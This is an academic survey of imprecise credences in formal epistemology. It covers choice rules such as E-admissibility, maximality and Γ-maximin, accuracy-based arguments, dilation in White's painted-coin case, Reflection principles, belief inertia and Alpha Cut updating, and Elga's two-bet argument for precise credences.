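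The same results apply if the agent never deliberately randomises but doesn't know which permitted option it will take, provided it has exact credences about this and gives every permitted option some chance. The calculation is then the same as for a coin.

Perhaps an agent's credences about its own picks should also be imprecise. Pettigrew and colleagues represent this with a set of picking strategies. E-admissibility, extended to such sets in one natural way, still forbids a set unless all its strategies fit a single probability function, since each function ranks a strategy tailored to it highest. Maximality can permit a set even when they don't, because the functions rank the strategies differently. It isn't clear how anyone would carry out such a plan, though tossing a coin of unknown bias is about the closest one could come.

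Another response is to value a rule by the best option it permits in each state of the world. None of these results hold under that valuation, but the best rule is then one that permits everything, and its value doesn't measure what the agent can expect to get. A defender might also say that an agent with several permitted options should consult an expert or gather more evidence before picking. But if the agent can do that, doing so was one of its options from the start, and the rule should have taken it into account.

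### How this differs from having a precise credence

An agent that uses E-admissibility and approves of its own strategy acts as if it had picked one function from its credal set. A permissivist with a precise credence acts in much the same way, except that she has the credence she acts on. In the ticket example, she would buy but never sell if her credence were 0.7, and refuse both trades if it were 0.5. Both strategies are among those that E-admissibility permits.

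Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far apart the two views are. In terms of Levi's distinction, the agent has to act as if its credal set were only a rough measurement of a precise probability. They point out that this doesn't mean the agent actually has a precise probability. An agent with the range [0.3, 0.7] can find a and b incomparable, which no agent with a precise credence would.

That is a difference in belief, but it's hard to find a difference in behaviour once the agent plans ahead. If it has adopted the strategy that fits 0.7, it will accept and refuse the same offers as someone with a credence of 0.7. Next week it could adopt a strategy that fits 0.4 without changing its beliefs, whereas the permissivist would consider such a switch a mistake. But if the agent plans for both weeks together, E-admissibility requires a single probability function to fit the whole plan.

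An agent can avoid all this by refusing to coordinate its choices. It might hold that a strategy is only a list of separate choices, and that nothing is wrong with accepting either ticket when only one offer will ever come. This is difficult to accept because the strategy loses 0.1 on every function in the agent's set. The agent can object to that loss without being averse to risk or caring about consistency for its own sake.

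For E-admissibility, self-recommendation weakens the argument from arbitrariness. According to that argument, an agent avoids an unsupported pick by keeping every credence function that its evidence allows. But to follow a strategy that its own rule permits, the agent has to let one of those functions, or several that agree, determine what it would do. That pick is just as arbitrary, even though it no longer affects what the agent believes.

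### Whether imprecise beliefs can be the most accurate

Beliefs face a similar test. An agent can ask whether its credences are the ones it should expect to be closest to the truth. Let inaccuracy be squared error again, so that a credence of q in H has an error of (1 − q)² if H is true and q² if it is false. An agent whose credence is p expects q to have an error of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

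Expected inaccuracy is smallest when q = p, so anyone with a precise credence expects it to be more accurate than any other. Measures of accuracy with this property are called strictly proper. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that they are also useful for paying forecasters, because a forecaster who wants the highest expected score will report their real credence. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (Pérez Carballo 2023) describes the property as a kind of immodesty.

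The resemblance to self-recommendation has a mathematical basis. In the earlier tennis example, with a £1 bet instead of a £10 one, choosing with a credence of q has an expected gain of pq − q²/2 pounds. This equals p/2 minus half the expected squared error of q, so the credence the agent expects to be most accurate is also the one she expects to be most profitable. Pettigrew traces this way of deriving accuracy measures from unknown decisions to Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein.

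Imprecise credences can't be immodest in the same way, at least if accuracy is measured by a number. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous numerical measure is strictly proper for imprecise probabilities. James Joyce holds that accuracy is what makes credences rational and that beliefs should sometimes be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't keep both views.

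A simple example shows why it is hard to score the accuracy of an imprecise credence. A credence of exactly 0.5 that a coin will land heads has a squared error of 0.25 however it lands. If we judge the range [0.3, 0.7] by whichever member is closest to the truth, its error is 0.09, so it is better than 0.5 whatever happens. But by that standard [0, 1] has no error, and nobody should believe anything more definite. If we judge the range by its worst member, its error is 0.49, and it is worse than 0.5 whatever happens. A suitably weighted average of the two errors would be exactly 0.25, which makes the range no better than 0.5.

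Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, turns this into a short proof about any credal set for heads and tails. The proof assumes that accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and changes continuously as a precise credence changes. It also assumes that no set of probability functions is dominated, meaning that no other belief state is more accurate in one case and at least as accurate in the other. Suppose the credal set has an accuracy of 0.6 when the coin lands heads. By continuity, some precise credence has the same accuracy when it lands heads. The two must then be equally accurate when it lands tails, or one would dominate the other. The precise credence is therefore exactly as accurate as the set in both cases, so a concern for accuracy can't require the set.

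One might object that the accuracy of an imprecise belief shouldn't be a precise number. Schoenfield has a separate argument for ranges centred on 0.5, such as the one Joyce recommends for a coin of unknown bias. Such a range treats heads and tails alike, so it is equally accurate however the coin lands, as is a credence of exactly 0.5. If the range were more accurate than the exact credence in one case, it would be more accurate in both, and would dominate it. So the exact credence is never less accurate than the range.

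The range is also never less accurate than 0.5, so accuracy couldn't require a credence of 0.5 even when the agent knows that the coin is fair, though almost everyone thinks the agent should then have that credence. Schoenfield concludes that people who base all rational requirements on accuracy should deny that the range is even permissible. They can then drop the assumption that no credal set is dominated. She doesn't conclude that everyone needs a precise credence about everything, since it might be indeterminate what attitude someone has.

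These results are fairly robust. Pérez Carballo reports that Berger and Das (2020) generalised Schoenfield's, finding that for any imprecise credence function, some precise one is at least as accurate however things turn out. He also points out that all the impossibility results assume that in each possible world, some precise credence function is the uniquely best one to have. This is hard to dispute for a coin, because if it lands heads, nothing could be closer to the truth than being certain that it would.

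### Replies to the accuracy arguments

Anyone who denies that accuracy is the source of all rational requirements can accept these proofs and keep imprecise credences. The evidence might require a range of credences, whether or not the range is more accurate. Joyce can't say this, because he holds that rules of evidence matter only as means to accuracy.

Jason Konek tries to defend imprecise credences on grounds of accuracy. According to Carr's summary in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, Konek measures a credal set's inaccuracy as a weighted average of the inaccuracy of its most and least accurate members. The weights depend on how much the agent cares about avoiding error compared with getting close to the truth. Carr objects that the right amount of imprecision then depends on this preference rather than on the evidence.

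This holds for squared error. If a range's error is 0.4 times the error of its worst member plus 0.6 times the error of its best, the range [0.4, 0.6] has an error of 0.24 however a coin lands, and no other range centred on 0.5 does better. An exact credence of 0.5 has a larger error, 0.25, whether the agent knows that the coin is fair or knows nothing about it.

Carr proposes comparing credences with objective chances instead of truth values. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the agent doesn't know which. The set {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} always has a member that matches the chance, while a credence of exactly 0.5 is off by 0.3 if the chance is 0.2 or 0.8. Carr first rules out any state that does worse than another when judged by its best member, which leaves only sets that include every possible chance. Among these, Carr rules out any that do worse when judged by their worst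 member, which excludes needlessly wide sets such as [0, 1]. The remaining sets cover exactly the range of chances that the evidence leaves open.

The order of the two steps matters. If the agent looked at worst members first, an exact credence of 0.5 would win, since it is never off by more than 0.3, while the set has a member that is off by 0.6 if the chance is 0.2 or 0.8. Starting with the best member gives the agent credit for a credence it can't pick out, which is similar to valuing a choice rule by the best option it permits. Without the second step, this approach would recommend complete ignorance.

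Chances also change over time. If someone has already tossed a fair coin out of sight, its chance of heads is now 0 or 1, so the proposal would require a credence ranging from 0 to 1, although 0.5 seems right. Carr responds by comparing credences with the chances at several times. Carr doubts that rationality ever requires imprecise credences, but offers the proposal as the best case for the view that it does.

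*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* responds to the impossibility theorems more practically, by including the person who will use the forecast to make decisions. The value of an imprecise forecast can then depend on how that person chooses when its probabilities disagree. This approach is reasonable for forecasts, but it gives an agent no independent reason to prefer one choice rule to another, because the agent would already need a choice rule to judge how good its imprecise beliefs were.

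## Dilation: when evidence makes beliefs less precise

Evidence often narrows the range of an agent's credences. In the earlier test for H, a positive result moved the range from [0.3, 0.7] to about [0.63, 0.90]. But some evidence widens the range, and sometimes the agent knows in advance that its range will widen whatever it learns. Statisticians and philosophers call this dilation. Dilation is a problem for stability because the agent can foresee a change in its beliefs, expects the change to be rational, and still doesn't make it now.

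### A fair coin with painted sides

The best-known example comes from Roger White. Jack has a coin that the agent knows is fair. Jack also knows whether some proposition X is true, while the agent knows very little about X. Jack paints over both sides of the coin so that nobody can see which is heads. He then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and tosses the coin in front of the agent.

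Suppose the agent's credence in X ranges over [0.1, 0.9], and let x be the probability that one function in its set gives X. Every function gives heads a probability of 0.5 and treats the toss as independent of X. The side marked "X" comes up if the coin lands heads and X is true, or if it lands tails and X is false. The probability of this is 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x), which is 0.5 whatever x is. The probability that the coin lands heads with "X" showing is 0.5x. Conditionalising gives:

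p(heads, given that "X" shows) = 0.5x / 0.5 = x

Each function's credence in heads becomes its prior credence in X, so the agent's credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to [0.1, 0.9]. If "not X" shows, each function's credence in heads becomes 1 minus its prior credence in X, which covers the same range.

White finds this hard to believe, since someone who knows so little about X seems to learn nothing about the coin by seeing "X". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that seeing "X" is irrelevant to heads only if x is exactly 0.5. Someone certain of X would treat "X" as proof that the coin landed heads, and someone certain that X is false would treat it as proof of tails. An agent with the range [0.1, 0.9] hasn't settled whether "X" is evidence for heads or for tails.

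If the agent kept its credence in heads at 0.5 after seeing "X", its credence in X would have to become exactly 0.5 too, because it would know that heads and X are either both true or both false. The same would happen if "not X" came up. Oddly, the agent could then get a precise credence in any proposition it knew nothing about by having someone write it on a coin this way and tossing the coin.

Part of the strangeness may also be unrelated to imprecision. Hart and Titelbaum, cited in the encyclopedia entry, argue that people have poor intuitions about learning that one thing is true if and only if another is. An agent with an exact credence of 0.9 in X should become 90% confident of heads on seeing "X", and many people would probably find that surprising too.

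### When dilation happens

Suppose the agent will learn either E or not-E. Its credence in A strictly dilates if, whichever it learns, the new range extends beyond the old one at both ends. Levi and Seidenfeld pointed out an example of dilation to the statistician I. J. Good after he published a theorem about the value of evidence in 1967. Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out general conditions for dilation in 1993, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld 1994) reviews them.

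For this to happen, E must raise the probability of A on some functions in the set and lower it on others. The function that gives A the lowest probability after the agent learns E must have given A a higher probability before, since the new value is below the old range. Likewise, the function that gives A the highest probability afterwards must have given it a lower one before. If the set is convex, it therefore also contains a function between these two on which A and E are independent.

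Dilation is also guaranteed if two requirements are met. Among the functions that give A its lowest probability, there is at least one on which E counts against A and at least one on which not-E does. Among those that give A its highest probability, there is at least one on which E counts in favour of A and at least one on which not-E does. The painted coin meets both requirements. Every function gives heads 0.5, which is therefore both its lowest and its highest probability, and "X" favours heads when x is above 0.5 and tails when x is below it.

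An exact credence is therefore easy to dilate, since it is enough that the functions in the agent's set disagree about whether the evidence supports the proposition or counts against it. The earlier test for H didn't cause dilation because a positive result supported H on every function.

### White's argument from the Reflection principle

White uses the painted coin to argue against imprecise credences. If an agent knows that it will rationally come to have some attitude after learning more, it seems it should have that attitude already. The Reflection principle captures this idea for precise credences. The most direct version for credal sets requires the agent's present credence in A, conditional on its later credence in A having the range S, to have the range S too. Before the toss, the agent is certain that its credence in heads will range over [0.1, 0.9], so this version requires its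 present credence to have that range.

But the agent knows that the coin is fair. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, describe the problem as a conflict between Reflection and David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that credences should match known chances. Few philosophers would give up the Principal Principle here, because widening the range before the toss would mean ignoring good evidence about the coin. It would also mean widening a credence without new evidence, which Builes and colleagues consider a mistake. (They use "dilating" for this kind of widening.)

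Joyce and others reply that White's argument treats the range as if it were the agent's whole attitude to heads. If "X" shows, every function in the agent's set gives heads the same probability as X, so the agent would swap a bet on heads for an equal bet on X. If "not X" shows, the same holds for not-X. So the agent does not know in advance which attitude to heads it will have. Each function in its set also obeys the original Reflection principle, since the average of x and 1 − x is 0.5.

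*Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (Molinari 2024) gives an example in which even the ranges for every proposition omit some information. In it, a bet pays 1 in the first of three possible states, loses 1 in the second and pays nothing in the third.

| Function | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| p₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
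| p₃ | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The convex hull of p₁ and p₂ gives every proposition the same range of probabilities as the convex hull of all three functions. But the bet is worth exactly 1/3 on the smaller set and anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3 on the larger one. Under maximality, an agent choosing between the bet and a sure 0.4 must take the money if she has the smaller set, but may take the bet if she has the larger one.

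Joyce's reply convincingly answers White's argument, but it doesn't remove the practical problem, because a bet on heads alone depends only on the range for heads, and the agent can predict that range exactly.

### Losing opinions without credences

Giving up credal sets wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Eva and Stern show that something like dilation follows from basic norms for comparing how likely things are, even if the agent has no numerical credences.

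Suppose the agent considers heads and tails equally likely but has no opinion about whether X is more likely than not-X. If "X" comes up, the only remaining possibilities are heads with X true and tails with X false. To think heads at least as likely as tails now, the agent must already have thought the first possibility at least as likely as the second. Adding tails with X true to both sides of this comparison makes X at least as likely as tails, and therefore heads at least as likely as not-X. Since the agent considers heads and tails equally likely, it must then have thought X at least as likely as not-X, but it had no such opinion. The same reasoning rules out thinking tails at least as likely as heads. So the agent loses its opinion about the coin, and it would also lose it if "not X" came up.

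This makes dilation a weaker objection to credal sets in particular, because anyone who thinks an agent may have no opinion about X has to accept this loss or reject a step in the reasoning. An agent with precise credences avoids the loss only by having an opinion about everything.

### What the agent can defer to

There should still be some sense in which an agent defers to its better-informed later self. One proposal, which Moss calls Identity Reflection, applies to the entire credal set. If P is the agent's present set and Q is any set it might have later:

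P, conditional on the later set being Q, = Q

In the coin example, the agent will have one credal set if "X" shows and a different one if "not X" shows. Supposing that it will have the first set therefore amounts to supposing that "X" shows. Conditionalising its present set on this gives exactly the first set, as the principle requires. Molinari proves that this holds for any credal set, convex or not, if the agent is certain that it will conditionalise pointwise on whichever of several exclusive possibilities turns out to be true. (The proof assumes that every function gives every state some probability.)

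Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, considers this principle hard to use. It applies to what an agent thinks on the supposition that she will later have some fully specified credal set, and people rarely have opinions about anything so detailed. Her alternative, Pointwise Reflection, uses only the later range for the proposition in question. Conditional on the later range for A being S, every function in the present set should give A a probability in S. The painted coin case satisfies this because 0.5 lies within [0.1, 0.9].

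Pointwise Reflection holds for any convex set if the agent is certain to conditionalise. On each function, the present probability of A is an average of the probabilities it might have later. If those all lie in the same interval, so does their average. But the principle can fail for sets that aren't convex. Molinari's example uses a painted coin and a credal set of just two functions, which give X probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Whichever side comes up, the agent's credence in heads will be {0.4, 0.6}. Its present credence is 0.5, which isn't in that set. An agent that leaves out the averages of two experts' opinions, to avoid adding a correlation that neither believes in, must therefore give up or weaken Pointwise Reflection.

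Even for convex sets, Pointwise Reflection is the weaker principle. Molinari imagines Lucy, who reads only newspapers that favour the Democrats. If the polls look good for the Democrats, her papers report them and she becomes 90% confident that the Democrats will win. Otherwise she hears nothing and her credence ranges over [0.01, 0.99]. Conditional on Lucy having a credence of 0.9, Martha and Stewart both have a credence of 0.9. Conditional on her having the wide range, Martha has the same range, but Stewart has a credence of exactly 0.5. Both satisfy Pointwise Reflection, though only Martha matches Lucy's uncertainty. Stewart's response makes sense if he has evidence that Lucy lacks, but no one has evidence that their own better-informed later self lacks.

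Identity Reflection is therefore the better account of how an agent that conditionalises should relate to its later beliefs. It also shows that dilation doesn't make those beliefs unstable in the way White suggests, because the agent already accepts each later credal set on the supposition that the relevant evidence comes in.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the painted coin lands heads and costs 0.4. The agent can buy it before the toss, or wait to see which side comes up and then decide, before anyone removes the paint. The expected gain from buying depends on x as follows:

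| Probability of X | Before the toss | After seeing "X" | After seeing "not X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Before the toss, Γ-maximin requires the agent to buy the ticket, since the expected gain is 0.1 on every credence function. After either result, the worst case is an expected loss of 0.3, so Γ-maximin requires the agent to refuse. An agent that foresees this knows it will gain nothing if it looks at the result first. It would therefore pay up to 0.1 extra to buy the ticket without looking, even though looking is free.

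Agents with precise credences never do this. Good proved that if evidence costs nothing and doesn't change the agent's utilities, choosing after learning it has at least as much expected utility as choosing before. The option the agent would have chosen without the evidence is still available afterwards. For each possible result, the agent picks that option or one at least as good by its new credences, so its expected utility averaged over the results can't be lower. If x is exactly 0.9, for example, the agent buys after seeing "X" and refuses after seeing "not X". Its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 for buying before the toss.

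Good's argument fails for Γ-maximin because the worst case changes with the result. Buying looks worst at x = 0.1 if "X" shows, and at x = 0.9 if "not X" shows. The plan to look and then buy regardless is worth 0.1 on every function, but the agent would abandon it after either result. (Some theorists change how worst-case reasoners update, so that they keep to such plans.)

Each of the agent's choices is reasonable by the standards of Γ-maximin. After "X" shows, a ticket on heads is as good as a ticket on X, and an agent that wants protection from the worst case wouldn't buy a ticket on X for 0.4 either. So the objection is to the combination of choices. It is harder to dismiss than the argument about Reflection, because the agent gives up 0.1 according to every function in its set.

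Maximality does a little better. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) considers a bet that gains $100 if the painted coin lands heads and loses $90 otherwise, and has an expected value of $5 before the toss. If the agent looks first, maximality permits it either to bet or not to bet, so the agent can't compare betting now with a definite outcome of looking. Molinari extends maximality to choices between sets of options, and the extended rule permits the agent either to look or to pay a small amount not to look.

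Bradley and Steele defend imprecise credences on the ground that, with a suitable version of maximality, looking at free evidence is always permissible. This is true, but it is weaker than Good's theorem, which implies that paying to avoid free evidence is a mistake. An agent that uses this version of maximality can't always judge it to be one.

An agent could recover Good's result by coordinating its choices as Pettigrew and colleagues describe. If it decided to act on the function with x = 0.5, for example, it would buy the ticket whichever side came up, and looking would not make it worse off. But it would then be acting as if it had a precise credence in X.

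### Trusting a better-informed self

Molinari's own reply is that an agent can value evidence by deferring to what it would think after learning it. This doesn't depend on a theory of how to make sequences of choices. Call a gamble desirable if it has positive expected utility on every function in the agent's set. Molinari proposes two principles:

- Strong Total Trust: on the supposition that the later self finds a gamble desirable, the agent finds it desirable now.
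- Weak Total Trust: on that supposition, the agent doesn't find it desirable to take the opposite side of the gamble.

Any agent that is certain to conditionalise pointwise satisfies both, under the same assumptions as before. Suppose it would find a gamble desirable after some results but not after others. Every function in its present set then gives the gamble positive expected utility conditional on each of the favourable results, and so also conditional on getting one or another of them. This holds even with dilation: whichever side of the painted coin comes up, the agent would still find it desirable to pay 5p for a £1 ticket on heads, and it finds that desirable now.

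Strong Total Trust also has a practical meaning. Suppose the agent has a default option and one alternative, and its later self will switch to the alternative only if it is better on every function. The agent then considers leaving the choice to its later self at least as good as taking the default, and strictly better if a switch is possible. In the ticket example, let buying be the default. Refusing is worse than buying on some functions whichever side comes up, so the later self never switches and the agent loses nothing by looking.

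This helps explain the practical disadvantage. The later self has no definite preference between buying and refusing, but Γ-maximin still requires it to refuse. Molinari grants that supporters of Γ-maximin may find this notion of desirability inadequate. For them, the principles describe only part of what the later self would do, and the reply doesn't show that they should welcome free evidence.

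The trust principles also apply only to choices between two options. Two credal sets can agree on every pairwise preference and still permit different choices from three options, as with maximality and E-admissibility earlier. Molinari leaves open whether the principles can cover such choices.

The trust principles do have one advantage over Identity Reflection: they allow an agent to defer to someone who isn't sure of being the expert. Suppose there are three possible states and three scientists, each of whom gives a different state a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The most accurate scientist is the one who favours the actual state, but that scientist is only 80% confident of being the most accurate. Conditional on the first scientist being the most accurate, Identity Reflection requires a credence of 0.8 in the state that scientist favours. But the first scientist is the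 most accurate only in that state, so the credence has to be 1. Nobody with coherent credences can therefore satisfy Identity Reflection for the most accurate scientist, but many can satisfy the trust principles.

The same problem arises for an agent that can't be sure what its later credences are, even once it has them. According to Molinari, Carr goes further and argues that if agents can rationally be uncertain about what rationality requires, precise credences can do everything that imprecise ones were meant to do.

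### Belief inertia

While dilation makes an agent's beliefs change when it seems they shouldn't, belief inertia keeps them from changing when they should. Suppose an agent's credence in H ranges over [0, 1], and it runs the earlier test, which gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. After a positive result, a function that gave H probability x gives it:

0.8x / (0.8x + 0.2(1 − x))

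As x goes from 0 to 1, this value also goes continuously from 0 to 1, so the agent's range is still [0, 1]. Leaving out 0 and 1 themselves makes no real difference. Ten positive results multiply the odds of H by about a million on every function, but a function that initially assigned H a probability of about one in 9.4 million still assigns it only 0.1, and others assign it less.

The problem is serious for anyone who thinks complete ignorance calls for the widest possible range of probabilities. Joyce's agent gives heads on the second coin every probability from 0 to 1. If its credal set includes functions that are certain of each possible bias, it can watch a hundred heads in a row and still have a range from just above 0 to 1. Castro and Hart use this problem to argue against the view that the evidence requires a single credal set.

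An inert belief state is also very stable. The agent never changes its range for H, and it satisfies Identity Reflection. But under Γ-maximin it won't pay anything for a bet on H, however much evidence it collects. Stability is therefore not enough to recommend a belief state.

The statistician Peter Walley accepts inertia as a consequence of starting with no opinions, and recommends starting close to that state instead. Rinard argues that the range [0, 1] is never a legitimate belief state, or at least that we never need it to represent one. An agent with a slightly narrower range does learn quickly. Five positive results raise the bottom of [0.01, 0.99] to about 0.91. But if the bottom had been 0.0001, the same results would have raised it to only about 0.09. So the agent's later beliefs depend heavily on how close to 0 its range began, and an ignorant agent has no evidence about where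 it should begin.

Narrowing the range isn't always enough either. A credal set with the range [0.1, 0.9] is also inert if all the evidence is irrelevant to H under the functions at its ends. The agent has to consider how evidence would change the probability each function assigns to H, as well as what that probability is now.

Moss argues for a different kind of solution, which uses global constraints to address both belief inertia and violations of Reflection. A global constraint applies to the set of credence functions as a whole, whereas probabilistic coherence and conditionalisation normally apply to each function separately. A simple example is a limit on how wide a range may be, since no single function is wide or narrow. If rationality includes such constraints, an agent's credal set can be defective even though every function in it is a perfectly good credence function.

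### Changing the update rule

An agent can avoid inertia by dropping functions that predicted the evidence badly. Pointwise updating already drops those that gave the evidence a probability of 0. A rule called Alpha Cut extends this with a number α between 0 and 1. The agent finds the highest probability that any function in its set gave the evidence, drops every function that gave it less than α times that probability, and conditionalises the rest. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences, and illustrates in detail how an agent using Alpha Cut can learn from a maximally wide set.

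Suppose the agent's set contains one function for every possible bias of a coin, and α is 0.75. The function that is certain of heads gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1. If that toss lands heads, the agent drops every function that gave heads a probability below 0.75, so its credence that the next toss will land heads now ranges over [0.75, 1].

A single toss seems rather weak evidence for such a large change. Applying the cut after every toss also makes the order of the evidence matter. A head followed by a tail leaves the biases from 0.75 to 0.8125, while a tail followed by a head leaves those from 0.1875 to 0.25. An agent that waited for both tosses before cutting would keep every bias from 0.25 to 0.75. The agent can avoid this order dependence by always going back to its original set and judging each function by all the evidence so far, but then its current credal set no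 longer determines how it should learn.

*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) tested Alpha Cut in computer simulations of betting on coins with biases of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on heads at a random price, bet on tails at one minus that price, or abstain. Each test had 1,000 games with the same coin, and the players remembered all earlier tosses.

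One player, Stan, started with a precise credence function that was uniform over all possible biases. Two other players had imprecise credences. Their set ranged from the credences someone would have after seeing 99 heads and one tail to those someone would have after seeing 99 tails and one head. One of these two players updated pointwise and the other used Alpha Cut with α = 0.75. Both chose by a Hurwicz rule that gave the best case a weight of 3/4, because this had worked best for imprecise players in earlier studies.

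Peden and colleagues found no significant difference between pointwise updating and Alpha Cut. Both players did about as well as Stan on coins that weren't strongly biased, but worse on coins that were. Their example shows why. A player has seen eight heads in nine tosses, and the price of a bet on heads is 0.7:

| Player | Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 0.82 | 0.18 | heads |
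| Pointwise updating | [0.08, 0.98] | [0.02, 0.92] | tails |
| Alpha Cut | [0.74, 0.98] | [0.69, 0.92] | tails |

If the coin's bias is 0.9, betting on heads is right. Alpha Cut raises the lower limit for heads, but also for tails, and the bet on tails costs only 0.3. Peden and colleagues also tried a version that used only the interval for whichever side had come up more often. It did as well as Stan on strongly biased coins but did badly on coins close to fair.

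The results depend partly on how wide the imprecise players' initial set was. They would have done better with a narrower set, but it would have represented knowing nothing about the coin less faithfully. Peden and colleagues call this trade-off the Ambiguity Dilemma. The study covers one kind of decision and one value of α, so it doesn't show that Alpha Cut never helps.

A more basic problem is that the intervals for heads and tails are inconsistent, since no probability function can give heads at least 0.74 and tails at least 0.69. An agent that bought any bet priced below the bottom of its range would pay up to 73p for a bet that pays £1 on heads and up to 68p for one that pays £1 on tails. At those prices, it would spend £1.41 on two bets that together pay exactly £1.

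In this version of the rule, the lower limit for heads is α times the upper limit, which brings back a kind of inertia. An agent that starts with a maximally wide set has the range [0.75, 1] after one head and still has it after 200 heads in a row. Judging each possible bias by the whole sequence would avoid this, because only biases above about 0.9986 give 200 heads a probability of at least 0.75.

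But Alpha Cut doesn't prevent dilation in White's example. Every function gives "X" a probability of exactly 0.5, so the agent drops none of them, and its credence in heads widens as before.

The agent also loses the form of Reflection that survives dilation. For example, the earlier agent with one function for every possible bias now has a set that, conditional on the first toss landing heads, gives heads on the second toss every probability above 0, up to 1. Yet it knows that if the first toss does land heads, its range will be [0.75, 1]. Under Γ-maximin, it would refuse to commit now to buying a £1 bet on heads on the second toss for 70p if the first lands heads. After seeing the first toss land heads, it would insist on buying that bet.

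## Sequences of bets and the choice of whole plans

An agent with imprecise credences can run into trouble even when it learns nothing. Elga uses two bets on a proposition H to argue that credences should be precise. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent must accept or refuse bet A before it is offered bet B, but it knows from the start that it will be offered both. It cares only about money, and its opinion about H doesn't change. Suppose its credence in H ranges over [0.1, 0.8].

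| Choices | If H | If not H | Expected gain when p(H) = p | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | −5 | 12.5 |
| Accept only B | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Accepting both bets wins $5 whether or not H is true. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both and give up a sure $5. He doesn't think the agent has to accept both, since an agent that is confident of H may prefer to take only bet B.

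An agent with a precise credence in H never refuses both bets. Bet A is worth accepting if that credence is below 0.6, and bet B if it is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth accepting. If the agent's credence is instead the range [0.1, 0.8], each bet has a positive expected gain on some credence functions in the agent's set and a negative one on others. Permissive rules such as E-admissibility and maximality treat each bet as optional, so they seem to let the agent refuse both.

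### Elga's case against the possible rules

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, spells out three requirements that Elga places on a choice rule for imprecise credences:

- Acceptance: an agent that knows both bets are coming may not refuse both.
- Imprecision: the rule must not permit exactly what it would permit an agent with a single probability function in every decision.
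- Separability: the rule must treat bet B the same way whether the agent has refused bet A or never had the chance to take it.

Elga argues that no rule meets all three, and that perfectly rational agents therefore have precise credences.

Permissive rules fail Acceptance. Elga admits he has no further argument for Acceptance and asks readers to picture an agent that refuses both bets. Strict rules, such as the midpoint rule, fail Imprecision. For the credence range [0.1, 0.8], the midpoint rule sets the value of a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga finds it just as strange for unspecific evidence to support a price of exactly $45 as to support a credence of exactly 0.45.

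He then considers three ways of linking the two decisions. The agent could narrow its credences to fit what it has done, so that refusing bet A shrinks its range to [0.6, 0.8] and makes bet B attractive. But then someone who isn't sure whether it will rain would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of dry weather by putting on a suede jacket, even though neither choice is evidence about the weather.

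The agent could instead leave its credences alone and form a plan to accept bet B when it refuses bet A. Or it could treat each refusal as permissible but the sequence of two refusals as irrational. Elga makes the same objection to both proposals. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is considering bet B. In one situation she has already refused bet A, and in the other nobody offered it to her. Her beliefs about H and the amounts she can win or lose on bet B are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take bet B in one and leave it optional in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors, and thinks Sally has no reason to stick to a plan unless she minds breaking it.

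*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) corrects two substantive claims. Elga had listed Γ-maximin among the rules that allow the agent to refuse both bets, but it doesn't. He had also said that the midpoint rule makes agents bet as if they had precise probabilities. Sarah Moss showed him that it doesn't always do so, which makes the rule even less attractive.

### Whether refusing both bets is irrational

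If the agent treats the whole situation as a choice among the four rows of the table, it can rule out refusing both bets without considering how likely H is, because accepting both is better on every credence function. But this only eliminates refusing both as a plan. Once the agent has refused bet A, it has to choose between accepting bet B and doing nothing, and on its current credences either is permissible. To make the first comparison binding at that later point, it needs something like the planning or sequence proposal, and so has to answer Elga's objection about Sally.

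Others deny that refusing both is irrational. Levi accepted that his theory could allow it, because he thought an agent need not use the same probability function in separate decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2. Seidenfeld couldn't say whether that was cowardice, but he was sure that such a person could be rational.

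In *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), Moss defends a limited version of this reply. She compares an agent with imprecise credences to someone facing a moral dilemma, who acts by identifying with one side and can later change their mind. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016), Mahtani reports that Moss looks for signs of a genuine change of mind, such as a long gap between the two bets or evident mental effort. Mahtani grants that refusing both bets might then be reasonable, but points out that we can easily remove these features from the case. Refusing both still looks foolish if the bets come seconds apart and concern something hardly worth agonising over, so Moss's reply limits Elga's requirement without refuting it.

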